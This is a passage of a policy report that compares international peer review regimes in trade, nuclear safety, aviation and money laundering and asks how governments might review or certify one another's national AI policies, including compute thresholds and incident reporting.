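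Washington defended its trade policy as serving American workers and national security. According to Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, the delegation insisted that it would pursue this policy whatever the WTO rules were, though this is his paraphrase and he is a critical observer. The review had no visible restraining effect on export controls. Kanth reports that China complained on the second day that Washington had put 36 more Chinese entities on its export control list within 24 hours of the ambassador declaring commitment to the trading system.

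In their clearest request, a large majority of members publicly asked the United States to lead the reform of the deadlocked appeals court so that the dispute system would be fully working by 2024. *US seeks DS reform on own terms despite calls for AB's restoration* (Kanth, 2022) reports that the United States answered that it wanted reform too, but on its own terms. The deadline passed, and three years after the request the United States had not met it. In the WTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Director-General could report only that a committee chair was holding "low-key informal consultations" on how to move the work forward.

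The next review of the United States is a year late, with the hearing now set for December 2026, so the US government has not yet had to answer questions at a review about its 2025 tariff increases. Meanwhile, American diplomats have continued to take part in other members' reviews. USTR's *WTO Remarks and Mentions* lists statements on the United Kingdom, Guatemala and Vanuatu in the last three months of 2025 and on The Gambia in 2026.

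Diplomats disagree about how the December hearing will go. One anonymous envoy told Kanth that everyone would be "bombarding the US with questions" about whether it still belonged to the system it had helped to create. Another, also anonymous, feared that governments under American pressure would offer only "niceties". Peer review has this weakness in any field, because the officials who ask the questions represent governments that may need something from the state under review.

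### The tariffs of 2025

Critics can point to a poor record in the most important cases. Fifteen reviews of the United States did not prevent the tariffs of 2025, and nine reviews of China did not produce figures for its support to the largest industries. The United States and the EU did not wait for those figures and had begun to raise barriers against Chinese goods by the time of China's 2024 hearing, according to AJOT's *WTO cites lack of transparency on China industrial subsidies*.

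The wider trading system has also become less stable, even with policy reviews in place. One WTO indicator, the share of world imports affected by import measures, rose from 12.6% in 2024 to 19.7% in October 2025, largely because of new tariffs. The basic rules still govern most trade. In mid-2025 about 74% of world goods trade took place on most-favoured-nation terms, under which a member charges the same tariff to all other members, and the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook* (2026) puts the share at 72%. Nobody can say how much policy reviews contribute to this, because binding commitments and commercial interest support the same rules.

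The mechanism was built to inform governments, and its founding text rules out using it for enforcement. That is a good reason not to blame it, at least as far as the tariffs are concerned. They were public from the day Washington announced them, the secretariat counted them in its monitoring reports within months, and no one imposed them out of ignorance of WTO rules.

Trade policy review has been less successful on subsidies. Its first aim is to make members' policies transparent, and it has not done this for China's subsidies, the most contested question about the world's largest exporter. The review did provide an impartial statement that the information was missing. That has some value, since China could dismiss an American accusation as rivalry more easily than a finding by staff who work for all 166 WTO members.

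The second case is the closer comparison for AI. Governments usually publish their AI laws, and a competent secretariat could compile them easily. But the state under review decides how much to release about its spending on chips, the results of safety tests and the way officials apply the rules, as with China's investment funds.

### Reform after Yaoundé

WTO members went into the organization's fourteenth ministerial conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, with proposals to repair the notification system. The United States' *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) has a section on stronger incentives for members to file the notifications they are already required to file. It links the failure to file to countries whose economic systems the United States considers incompatible with WTO principles. In the same paper, the United States asks members to agree on an authoritative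 interpretation of the essential security exception. Such an agreement would affect transparency indirectly, because governments often justify export controls on security grounds and may be reluctant to explain them.

The conference did not settle these questions. According to the headline in *News Updates*, a page of China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), members agreed to consult on the main outstanding issues as soon as possible. Barloon, the American ambassador, said in May that the United States was disappointed that members "could not deliver on key outcomes" (*WTO General Council Meeting*, 2026). But several trade envoys told Kanth that the United States alone had blocked any decisions, including those on reform. Kanth does not name the envoys, so it is unclear who was to blame. Neither account mentions a new transparency duty or a penalty for members that fail to notify.

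Talks resumed in Geneva, and at the July session most countries opposed the American principles for reform, again according to Kanth's unnamed envoys. They disagreed mainly about matters other than notification, such as whether smaller groups of members may make agreements among themselves and how much special treatment developing countries should receive. Notification has become tied to these larger disputes, which makes a separate agreement on it less likely. Envoys also expect members to ask at the December review when the United States will notify its own trade deals.

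## Does review change more when a bad result has consequences?

Governments appear to change their laws faster when a bad review can cost them money or access. The best evidence comes from reviews of money laundering rules, where an international body publishes a list of states with weak rules. It is much less clear whether those states then apply their new laws. For comparison, reviews of nuclear safety and trade policy carry no penalty, while a poor aviation audit can lead other states to restrict flights.

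### Nuclear safety

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party writes a national report on how it meets its obligations, and the other parties send written questions. All the parties then meet in Vienna, normally every three years, and split into groups to discuss each country's report. The International Atomic Energy Agency organises the meetings but, unlike the WTO secretariat, does not write its own report on each country. A party that reports badly, or not at all, faces no penalty.

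Almost every state with nuclear power plants has joined, although Iran did not join for years after its Bushehr plant started up in 2011. Parties without plants are less reliable, and some send no report or skip the meeting. The parties postponed their 2020 meeting because of the pandemic and merged it with the next one in 2023, so six years passed between meetings.

Critics object to the secrecy of the process and its reliance on self-reporting by states. The convention keeps the debates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked hard questions. It also sets out general principles instead of detailed standards, which leaves a lot of room to dispute whether a country complies.

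The convention requires each party to separate its nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Japan had been through four review meetings by March 2011, yet its regulator still belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted the industry. The government set up an independent regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. The reviews had not been enough to cause that change, though a single case cannot show how many smaller weaknesses they corrected elsewhere.

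Switzerland then proposed a binding duty to design new plants so that an accident would not cause lasting contamination beyond the site, and to upgrade older plants towards the same goal. The parties could not agree on it, so in 2015 they settled for a declaration without legal force.

### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited its members since 1999. Its auditors examine how a government supervises aviation, and leave individual airlines and aircraft to that government. They work from a fixed list of several hundred questions in eight areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. For example, they might ask whether the law lets inspectors ground an unsafe aircraft, or whether the inspectors have the necessary training.

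ICAO turns the answers into a percentage, which it publishes:

score = (satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply to the state) × 100

If 600 questions apply to a country and it satisfies the auditors on 450, it scores 75%. Every question counts equally, so a country can score fairly well despite a serious problem. ICAO therefore publishes a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, when it finds a serious risk that the country has not dealt with.

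ICAO cannot ground airlines. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, a state must recognise another state's aircraft and crew certificates only if that state meets ICAO's minimum standards. A government that doubts another country's oversight therefore has a legal basis for restricting that country's airlines. The United States and the European Union make their own assessments, and both have restricted or banned airlines because of weak supervision in the airlines' home countries.

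In 2015, ICAO issued a public warning about Thailand's aviation oversight, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Within months the Thai government had replaced its aviation regulator, and the new regulator began recertifying the airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025. A state that satisfies its reviewers may therefore still wait years for other governments to restore access.

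It is harder to show that a higher score makes flying safer. Fatal accidents are so rare that a small country may go ten years without one, whether its supervision is good or bad. Rich countries also tend to have well-staffed regulators, newer aircraft and better airports, so a link between scores and accident rates would not prove that supervision reduced accidents. The score is best understood as a measure of the government's capacity to supervise.

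### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has the most developed system of grades and consequences. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but regional bodies apply its standards almost everywhere. FATF and these bodies assessed 194 jurisdictions in the 2014 to 2024 round (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, *No Country for Dirty Money?*, 2025).

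Assessors visit the country, interview officials and private firms, and study documents and data. They then grade the country on technical compliance and effectiveness. The technical compliance grades show how fully its laws and institutions meet each of 40 recommendations, from "not compliant" to "compliant". The effectiveness grades cover 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually prosecute money launderers. FATF's plenary meeting approves the report, and a follow-up report three years later records what has changed.

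FATF can publicly list a country with too many failing grades, but first gives it time to show improvement. Most listed countries go on the "grey list" of states that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under closer monitoring. Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions. The "blacklist" is for states that do not cooperate, such as Iran and North Korea, and FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against them.

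Being blacklisted for weak controls on terrorist financing can be costly for a country, because regulators in the main financial centres require banks to check risky customers more closely and fine banks that don't. Banks therefore treat the list as a sign of risk and move business elsewhere, which gives the listed government a reason to change its laws. Morse (2019) calls this "market enforcement" in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*.

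### Did the list produce new laws?

The 2019 article concludes that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. In a later talk about her book on the subject, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, the year before the present listing system began, and that more than 100 had them about six years later. Sixty months after listing, she said, nearly all listed countries had such a law, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries over the same length of time. She also said listed countries were eight times as likely as unlisted ones to adopt such a law.

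The listed and unlisted countries already differed before any listing. FATF lists countries because their rules are weak, and none of the countries it later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Besides facing a threat, a listed government receives a specific account of what it must fix, and FATF checks on its progress. Some of the change may come from this closer attention, which a review could provide without any penalty.

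Other evidence suggests that consequences matter. Morse found that the countries quickest to comply were those for which cross-border banking mattered most. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries, so a shortage of lawyers or money is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Banks in several listed countries lobbied for stricter regulation, which they rarely do, and so did remittance firms in the Philippines.

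Fracassi and colleagues deal more cleanly with the differences between countries. FATF sets the order of its evaluations at the start of each round, mainly by when it last reviewed each country, so a government cannot easily choose when it is evaluated. The researchers could therefore compare countries under evaluation with countries whose turn had not come. This is close to the kind of test that research on trade policy review lacks.

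One study of Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluations found that more than 85% of the improvement in compliance came in the three years between the evaluation and the follow-up report, and less than 15% in the roughly seven years before the next evaluation. Compliance therefore improved at least thirteen times as fast per year in the first period. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because FATF revises its standards between rounds, so a country can lose marks without weakening its laws.

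The result is strong evidence that FATF's reviews change policy, but it does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because every country under evaluation faces both an examination and the possibility of listing. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare these countries with similar ones that went through the same examination but could not be listed.

### How much does a listing cost?

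Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which FATF had listed. A country in economic trouble may lose foreign capital whether or not it is listed, so the researchers had to control for many other influences. They used a machine-learning method to select, from 2,842 possible control variables, the ones that best predicted either capital flows or listing.

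They estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of listing. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that is about $1.9 billion less per quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending all fell. Inflows recovered within a few quarters.

The estimate depends on how many quarters around the announcement the researchers count as the listing period. Their main result uses three quarters on either side. With only one, the fall is 4.8%. Listings also account for only about 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual cases could greatly affect the estimate.

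Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) obtained smaller figures in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million in the example. Most of the fall occurred in emerging and developing countries and in economies more open to trade and foreign capital.

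Earlier studies disagree more widely. Kida and Paetzold summarise several, including work by Kudrle, by Balakina and colleagues, and by Morse:

| Source | Flow measured | Countries and period | Change linked to listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | Cross-border bank business | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |
| Balakina and colleagues | Cross-border bank flows | 126 (29 listed), 2000–2015 | More money leaving, no clear change in money arriving |
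| Morse | Bank lending from abroad | 39 (10 listed), 2010–2015 | Down 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows | 81 (28 listed), 2000–2017 | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank and capital inflows | Several datasets | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Lagarda and Verastegui warn that results in this field are sensitive to the choice of countries and the definition of listing. For example, the fall in bank lending is based on ten listed countries, and with all 47 included it shrinks to about 2%, too little to distinguish from no effect. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) finds that listing was associated with worse economic indicators mainly between 2008 and 2015, and with some better ones later. One possible reason is that since February 2016 FATF has added only countries that commit to a plan of action, so investors may now also see a listing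 as a sign that reform is coming.

Listing probably reduces inflows to some countries, but the size of the loss is uncertain and 7.6% looks like a high estimate. A smaller loss would not necessarily make the list less effective at changing laws, because governments act on what they expect to happen. A finance minister whose banks predict severe harm is unlikely to wait for balance-of-payments data before acting.

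FATF also has little control over the penalty, because banks decide how far to withdraw. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss after a country left the list. They suggest that banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. Morse reported that for a time no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru, though she did not attribute this to listing alone. Much of this kind of harm falls on people who had no part in writing the country's laws.

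### Laws that nobody applies

Passing a law is the easiest way to improve a grade. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states comply fully or largely with FATF's instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst. Leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

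FATF's effectiveness grades for countries are low. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index* converts them to percentages and reports that the world average fell from 30% to 28% in two years. Part of the fall could be due to which countries were evaluated in that period, but even 30% is poor for a system that began in 1989. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite an argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

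Enforcement does seem to respond somewhat to review. Fracassi and colleagues found that detected money-laundering cases rose by 31% in countries that went through an evaluation, relative to those that did not. They found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the following four years. Their crime data are noisy and four years may be too short, so this does not prove that the reviews failed, but whether the system achieves its main purpose remains unproven. The evaluations also appear to have reduced cross-border trade by about 4%.

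FATF has tried to close the gap by putting more weight on effectiveness, first in the round that began in 2014 and again in the one that began in late 2025. Effectiveness is harder to assess than the text of a law. To judge whether a country prosecutes enough launderers, assessors need some idea of how much laundering takes place there, and Morse notes that there is hardly any good data on this.

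### What makes consequences possible

FATF and ICAO each have a detailed standard that nearly every government accepts and a way to turn an audit into a result that outsiders can use. Other countries or their banks also control access that the reviewed state needs. The nuclear convention has common principles but gives no grade, and its parties have not agreed on any form of access they could withhold from a state that falls short.

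AI has no comparable standard. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and international experts, describes governance as fragmented, with countries differing in their priorities and their capacity to govern. The EU and California use different compute thresholds, and China uses none. Countries could more plausibly agree on a few duties. For example, the EU and California both require developers to report serious incidents, and reviewers could ask every government whether it has such a rule.

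Reviewers could grade AI laws much as FATF grades technical compliance, by checking whether a country has a testing duty, an incident-reporting rule and a regulator with the power to act. But they have no accepted way to measure whether the tests catch dangerous models. A state that could lose access to chips after a bad grade would have a strong reason to present its evidence favourably, so the grade would deserve little trust unless reviewers had independent access to the facts.

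AI is most like aviation and banking in that access can be restricted. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, and large markets such as the EU can set conditions for the models sold there. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies on this kind of leverage in a proposal that borrows from both ICAO and FATF. But the leverage is very uneven. A country that buys its chips abroad could lose a great deal after a bad review, while the United States, which hosts most of the known compute, would stand to lose much less.

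## Who already reviews national AI policies?

Several organizations collect or assess information about national AI policies, but none appears to run anything like a WTO review, in which every member must regularly answer other governments' questions. The OECD and UNESCO review countries that request it. A European treaty will require governments to report on their AI policies, but it is not yet in force. The most detailed recent comparison that includes both the United States and China comes from an organization in Beijing, which used public documents and did not need either government's consent.

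### The OECD's database and country reviews

In May 2019 the OECD's members and several other countries adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. The principles call for AI systems that respect human rights and are transparent, robust and safe. They also make five recommendations for national policy, such as investing in research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market. They are too general to judge compliance by, since a government could call its policy "safe" whether or not it requires developers to test their models.

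The OECD runs a public database of AI policies to help countries apply the principles. It has profiles of 89 states, according to Schwab and colleagues. Users can look up a country's strategies, laws and programmes, but they often cannot learn which duties a law imposes, on whom, or with what legal force.

Aaronson (2022), in *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI*, used the database to check whether governments evaluate their own AI policies. By August 2022, 61 countries and the European Union had posted 814 initiatives, or 780 without the blank and duplicate entries. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of these, but Aaronson found only four evaluations with a clear method, about 0.5% of the total. In her final count, 27 of the other claims had no link to an evaluation, eight linked to ordinary reports that described a programme but not whether it had met its aims, and three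 linked to error pages.

Governments may have done more evaluation than this suggests. National officials, not OECD staff, chose what to post, and they did not list everything. The OECD also pointed out that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it may have been too early to judge them, though some were much older. The count is now four years old, and OECD staff now add at least some of the entries. An OECD analyst, for example, wrote the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even so, dozens of governments' claims went unchallenged on a public website until an academic checked the links. Any delegate at a review hearing could have asked to see the evaluations.

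The OECD also writes full reviews of individual countries' AI policies, and published ones on Egypt and Germany in 2024. Its staff interview officials, companies and researchers, compare the country with others and publish recommendations. The German review covered compute, but mainly as a resource that researchers and firms need more of. The OECD reviews a country only if its government wants a review, and has no schedule for reviewing every member. Since 2025 it has collected reports from AI developers under a G7 code of conduct, but those cover the companies' practices rather than government requirements.

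### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO's members, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

UNESCO offers a readiness assessment to help governments follow the recommendation. A government volunteers, and a team of national experts works through a long questionnaire with UNESCO's support. The questions cover the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technology, including its computing capacity. The team consults officials, companies and civil society, and UNESCO publishes a country report with recommendations. Dozens of countries, most of them developing, have taken part.

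The assessment is probably most useful to governments that are writing their first AI strategy and have few specialists. It gives much less attention to severe risks from the most advanced models than to issues such as discrimination, privacy and access to technology. Other governments have no formal role in it, so the process gives them no chance to question answers they doubt.

### The Council of Europe's convention

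The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, but China has not signed. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories, including every member of the G7, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Albania's signature as recently as June 2026.

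A state that signs the Council of Europe's AI treaty becomes a party only once it ratifies it. According to the Council of Europe (2026), only the European Union has done so, on 15 May 2026. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that this was still the case in September. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state.

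The treaty therefore cannot take effect in 2026. According to the Council of Europe, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified in the last days of September, the earliest date would have been 1 January 2027.

Once the treaty is in force, each party must submit a report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which decides their format and could become a place where governments question one another. Portfolio describes the Conference as a forum that would interpret the treaty, follow its implementation and gradually develop shared expectations, though it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. The article suggests that the prospect of such a forum is one reason governments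 hesitate to ratify. It also cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". He argues that signing gives governments a reputation for supporting binding AI rules, while the text is flexible enough that they don't have to change much at home.

The treaty's scope would also limit any review of compute and severe risks. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption will often cover training a new model, the stage at which a compute threshold applies.

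Its membership may be uneven too. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the text were Latin American and the others were rich OECD countries. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part.

### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed the terms of two bodies, its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's experts summarise research on AI's capabilities, benefits and risks. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

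Neither the panel nor the Dialogue reviews individual states. The panel publishes some national figures, such as the American and Chinese shares of compute, but its task is to inform policy without prescribing it, and it does not judge whether a country's rules are adequate. At the Dialogue, a minister can describe the national AI law without taking questions. In climate policy, one body of scientists assesses the evidence and a separate process under the climate treaties reviews what each country reports. For AI, governments have so far created only the scientific body and a general forum.

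### The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) comes closer to a review of national policies. It assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for risks from the most capable AI systems, including agents. The countries include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Ethiopia. The report excludes military uses of AI.

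They divided preparedness into six dimensions and 22 indicators, then broke the indicators down into 130 yes-or-no questions that they could answer from public sources, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. They assessed laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and counted actions, such as investigations and emergency exercises, from the start of 2024.

The answers then place a country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (the highest) to D. The researchers did not add up points. They started with the conditions for tier S and worked downwards until the country met a full set. For incident reporting, the conditions are as follows:

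| Tier | What the researchers had to find |
|---|---|
| S | An official reporting channel, a duty to report, arrangements for sharing the information and a published record of a specific incident, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
| A | A channel, a duty to report and a published record of a specific incident |
| B | A channel, a duty to report or a sharing arrangement; or both a published record and an official response |
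| C | A published record or an official response |
| D | None of the above combinations |

A country that opened a reporting channel in 2025 and passed a law requiring developers to use it gets a B if its authorities have not yet published anything about a specific incident. The researchers count only tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", so this country would not qualify. They apply the same principle throughout the assessment: adopting a rule does not show that anyone applies it. This is a sensible response to FATF's problem with laws that exist only on paper, but it also marks down a country with a good new law and no incidents.

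**Results.** Countries do best on institutions and worst on holding the various companies and users in the AI supply chain accountable:

| Dimension | Share of assessments in tier S or A | Weakest indicator (countries in tier S or A, out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Resources for, and oversight of, the government's own AI governance (7) |
| Risk monitoring and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems, audits and detection of anomalies (6) |
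| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules on data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Only six countries reached the top two tiers on incident reporting, compared with 16 on setting and updating technical standards. More than 40% did so on independent verification, but the conditions are easy to meet. A government can reach tier A by recognising a voluntary certification scheme and publishing one finding about one AI system or organization, even if it cannot check what a leading developer claims about its newest model. "Verification" here means checking companies and products, not whether a government's own declarations are true.

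None of the 22 indicators concerns compute. The researchers define frontier AI by what systems can do and set no compute threshold, so the assessment would not show whether a government knows where its large data centres are or who is training models in them. The researchers give more attention to severe risks, linking catastrophic risks to indicators such as safety research, testing by experts who try to make a model misbehave, and controls on deployment.

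Rich countries were better prepared overall. That is plausible, but the poorest group includes only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so one country can greatly change the group's result.

The researchers did not calculate a total score for any country. They describe the sample as a tool for their own analysis and warn readers not to treat it as a ranking. A chart lists the countries alphabetically within income groups and gives each one's tier on every indicator, so readers could compile a ranking themselves. It would mean little, because an A for hosting conferences and joining standards committees would count as much as an A for controls on dangerous models.

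The World Internet Conference also warns that a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they listed. A government that publishes little will therefore do worse than an equally well-prepared government that publishes a lot. The method has no stage for governments to correct errors, whereas they can correct a draft from the WTO secretariat. The published results show only the 22 indicators, so readers cannot see most of the 3,120 underlying answers (130 for each of 24 countries).

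The report comes from the World Internet Conference, which began in 2014 as an annual event organized by China's internet regulator and a provincial government, and became an international organization headquartered in Beijing in 2022. The project's two leaders are Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge. Everyone in the writing group comes from Chinese institutions or the conference. The wider list of contributors includes Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French organization. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any country.

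This background does not make the results wrong, and scoring by published conditions for each tier leaves less room for favouritism than scoring by an expert's overall impression. Bias is more likely to come from the choice of questions. Several indicators reward a country for making companies register or file their AI systems with the state, which China does. Others reward company safety commitments and transparency reports, which are a larger part of the American approach. Officials from either country could reasonably refuse to accept a list of questions led by the other as neutral.

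### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues asked narrower questions in their August 2026 study. They checked the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions for rules on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain systems or uses, and reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty have rules or guidance in at least three of these areas, and eleven have them in all four. Only five have more than one provision in every area. Prohibitions cover uses of an AI system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so officials in many countries could act only after someone had misused a system. About four in five of the public bodies responsible for these rules received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a subject of regulation.

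The two studies show how much the count depends on what qualifies as a reporting duty. The World Internet Conference counted only rules that specifically addressed AI or explicitly mentioned it, and ignored general laws on cybersecurity and data protection. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in their sample mostly run through channels that governments built for other purposes. If a country's cybersecurity law would make a bank report a failure of its AI system, the country could have a reporting duty in practice, but the World Internet Conference could still record it as having none. The conference's figure of six countries out of 24 therefore probably understates how many governments would hear about a serious incident, though it may be a fair count of those that would hear about it from the model's developer.

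The mapping's researchers were more careful about missing rules, recording confirmed absences separately and asking people with local knowledge to check their findings. The mapping also covers Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the strictest duties on AI providers in the sample but are not among the Beijing researchers' 24 countries. But it omits the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, so it can describe only part of the problem.

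### What nobody does yet

| Exercise | Who assesses | Standard | Does the state have to agree? | How often | What is public | Compute and severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD database | Mostly nobody | None; it lists policies | Governments supply many entries | Continuous | The entries | Only if a listed policy covers them |
| OECD country reviews | OECD staff | OECD principles and comparison with other countries | Yes | On request | Report with recommendations | Supply of compute; severe risks are not the focus |
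| UNESCO | National experts with UNESCO | 2021 ethics recommendation | Yes | On request | Report with recommendations | Computing capacity; severe risks are not the focus |
| Council of Europe convention | Conference of the Parties, once it exists | The treaty | Yes, by ratifying | First report within two years, then periodically | Not yet settled | No rules on compute; severe risks only within the treaty's scope |
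| UN panel | 40 experts | None for states | No | Yearly | Report on the whole field | Both, but not as a review of national policy |
| World Internet Conference | Researchers, mainly in China | Its own 130 facts | No | Part of a planned annual series | Tiers on 22 indicators | Severe risks, but not compute |
| Twenty-jurisdiction mapping | Independent researchers | Its own four areas | No | No fixed cycle | Findings and part of the data | Severe risks; compute only in some definitions |

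Governments can already ask one another some questions about AI in reviews designed for other subjects. At the WTO they can ask about chip subsidies and export controls, and China complained about American export controls at the 2022 review of the United States. In the Human Rights Council's review, which covers every UN member about once every five years, they could ask about AI surveillance. But trade officials mainly want to know how a measure affects commerce, and human rights reviewers ask about rights. Neither review sets aside time to ask how a government would find out about a dangerous training run, or what it would do if a model failed a safety test.

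No existing body therefore seems to require states to answer other states' questions about both compute and severe-risk policy on a fixed cycle. The Council of Europe's treaty could come closest if enough states ratify it, but China has not joined it and much of the relevant activity is exempt.

The basic facts for such a review would be fairly easy to collect. Small teams of researchers have already compiled the rules of more than thirty jurisdictions from public sources, without any government's cooperation. A secretariat could start from similar work and then ask governments about what the documents leave out, such as how many large training runs the regulator knows about, how many incident reports it has received, and whether it has ever made a developer delay a release.

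## What has been proposed for reviewing or certifying states on AI?

Researchers have published several plans since 2023 for an international body to oversee AI, but only some would have it examine governments. The most detailed is jurisdictional certification, in which an international organization passes or fails each state's oversight of AI and certified states restrict trade with uncertified states. Two other plans focus on developers, data centres and chips. At least one plan, a framework from the World Internet Conference, names the WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism as a model.

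### How jurisdictional certification would work

Trager and colleagues, twelve researchers from universities, policy institutes and Microsoft, propose that states set up an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would deal only with civilian AI, which they define as all AI except what a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They exclude military AI because private firms do most of the leading work and arms control tends to be slow.

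The plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries create their own regulators and help other governments to do the same.
2. The IAIO works with these regulators and with firms to write minimum standards.
3. Each state that wants a certificate puts the standards into its own law.
4. The IAIO checks whether the law meets the standards and whether officials can reliably enforce it.
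5. Certified states refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain runs through an uncertified state. They may also refuse to sell chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
6. In a stronger version, a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate.

The researchers sketch a possible standard based on three licences. A developer would need the first to train or release a model above a compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations. Any firm that trains such models would need the second, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need the third, and their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. The example threshold looks low today. Colossus could in theory perform 10^24 operations in under an hour and a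 half, and the threshold is ten times higher in European law and a hundred times higher in Californian law. The researchers expected regulators to revise the figure over time.

Suppose a country copies this standard into its law but gives the new regulator four employees, none of whom can tell whether a data centre operator is reporting honestly. The IAIO could withhold the certificate because of the weak enforcement, even though the law itself meets the standard. The country's AI companies, including those that had done nothing wrong, would then lose their customers in every certified market.

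Much of the plan comes from existing organizations. The International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well its member states apply shipping rules. It cannot punish anyone, but ports elsewhere can turn away or detain ships from a state that falls short. Ships from other countries may also face inspections and delays after calling at that state's ports. In aviation, too, an agency audits states, and governments decide whose airlines may land. China, for instance, accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the international minimum. The plan also takes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) the idea of grading what a government achieves as well as what its laws require.

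### Why certify states and not firms?

Trager and colleagues propose that only the home government inspect an AI company, while an International AI Organization (IAIO) reviews the government. The main reason is to protect secrets. Testing an advanced model thoroughly may require access to its inner workings and to how the developer trained it. Foreign inspectors with that access could take the knowledge home, and Trager and colleagues cite a belief that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in this way to learn about nuclear technology.

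They also expect national regulators to react faster than an international one. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay a decision for a long time. A national regulator could suspend a licence. Governments would also keep some freedom over how they meet the standards, which makes the arrangement easier to accept.

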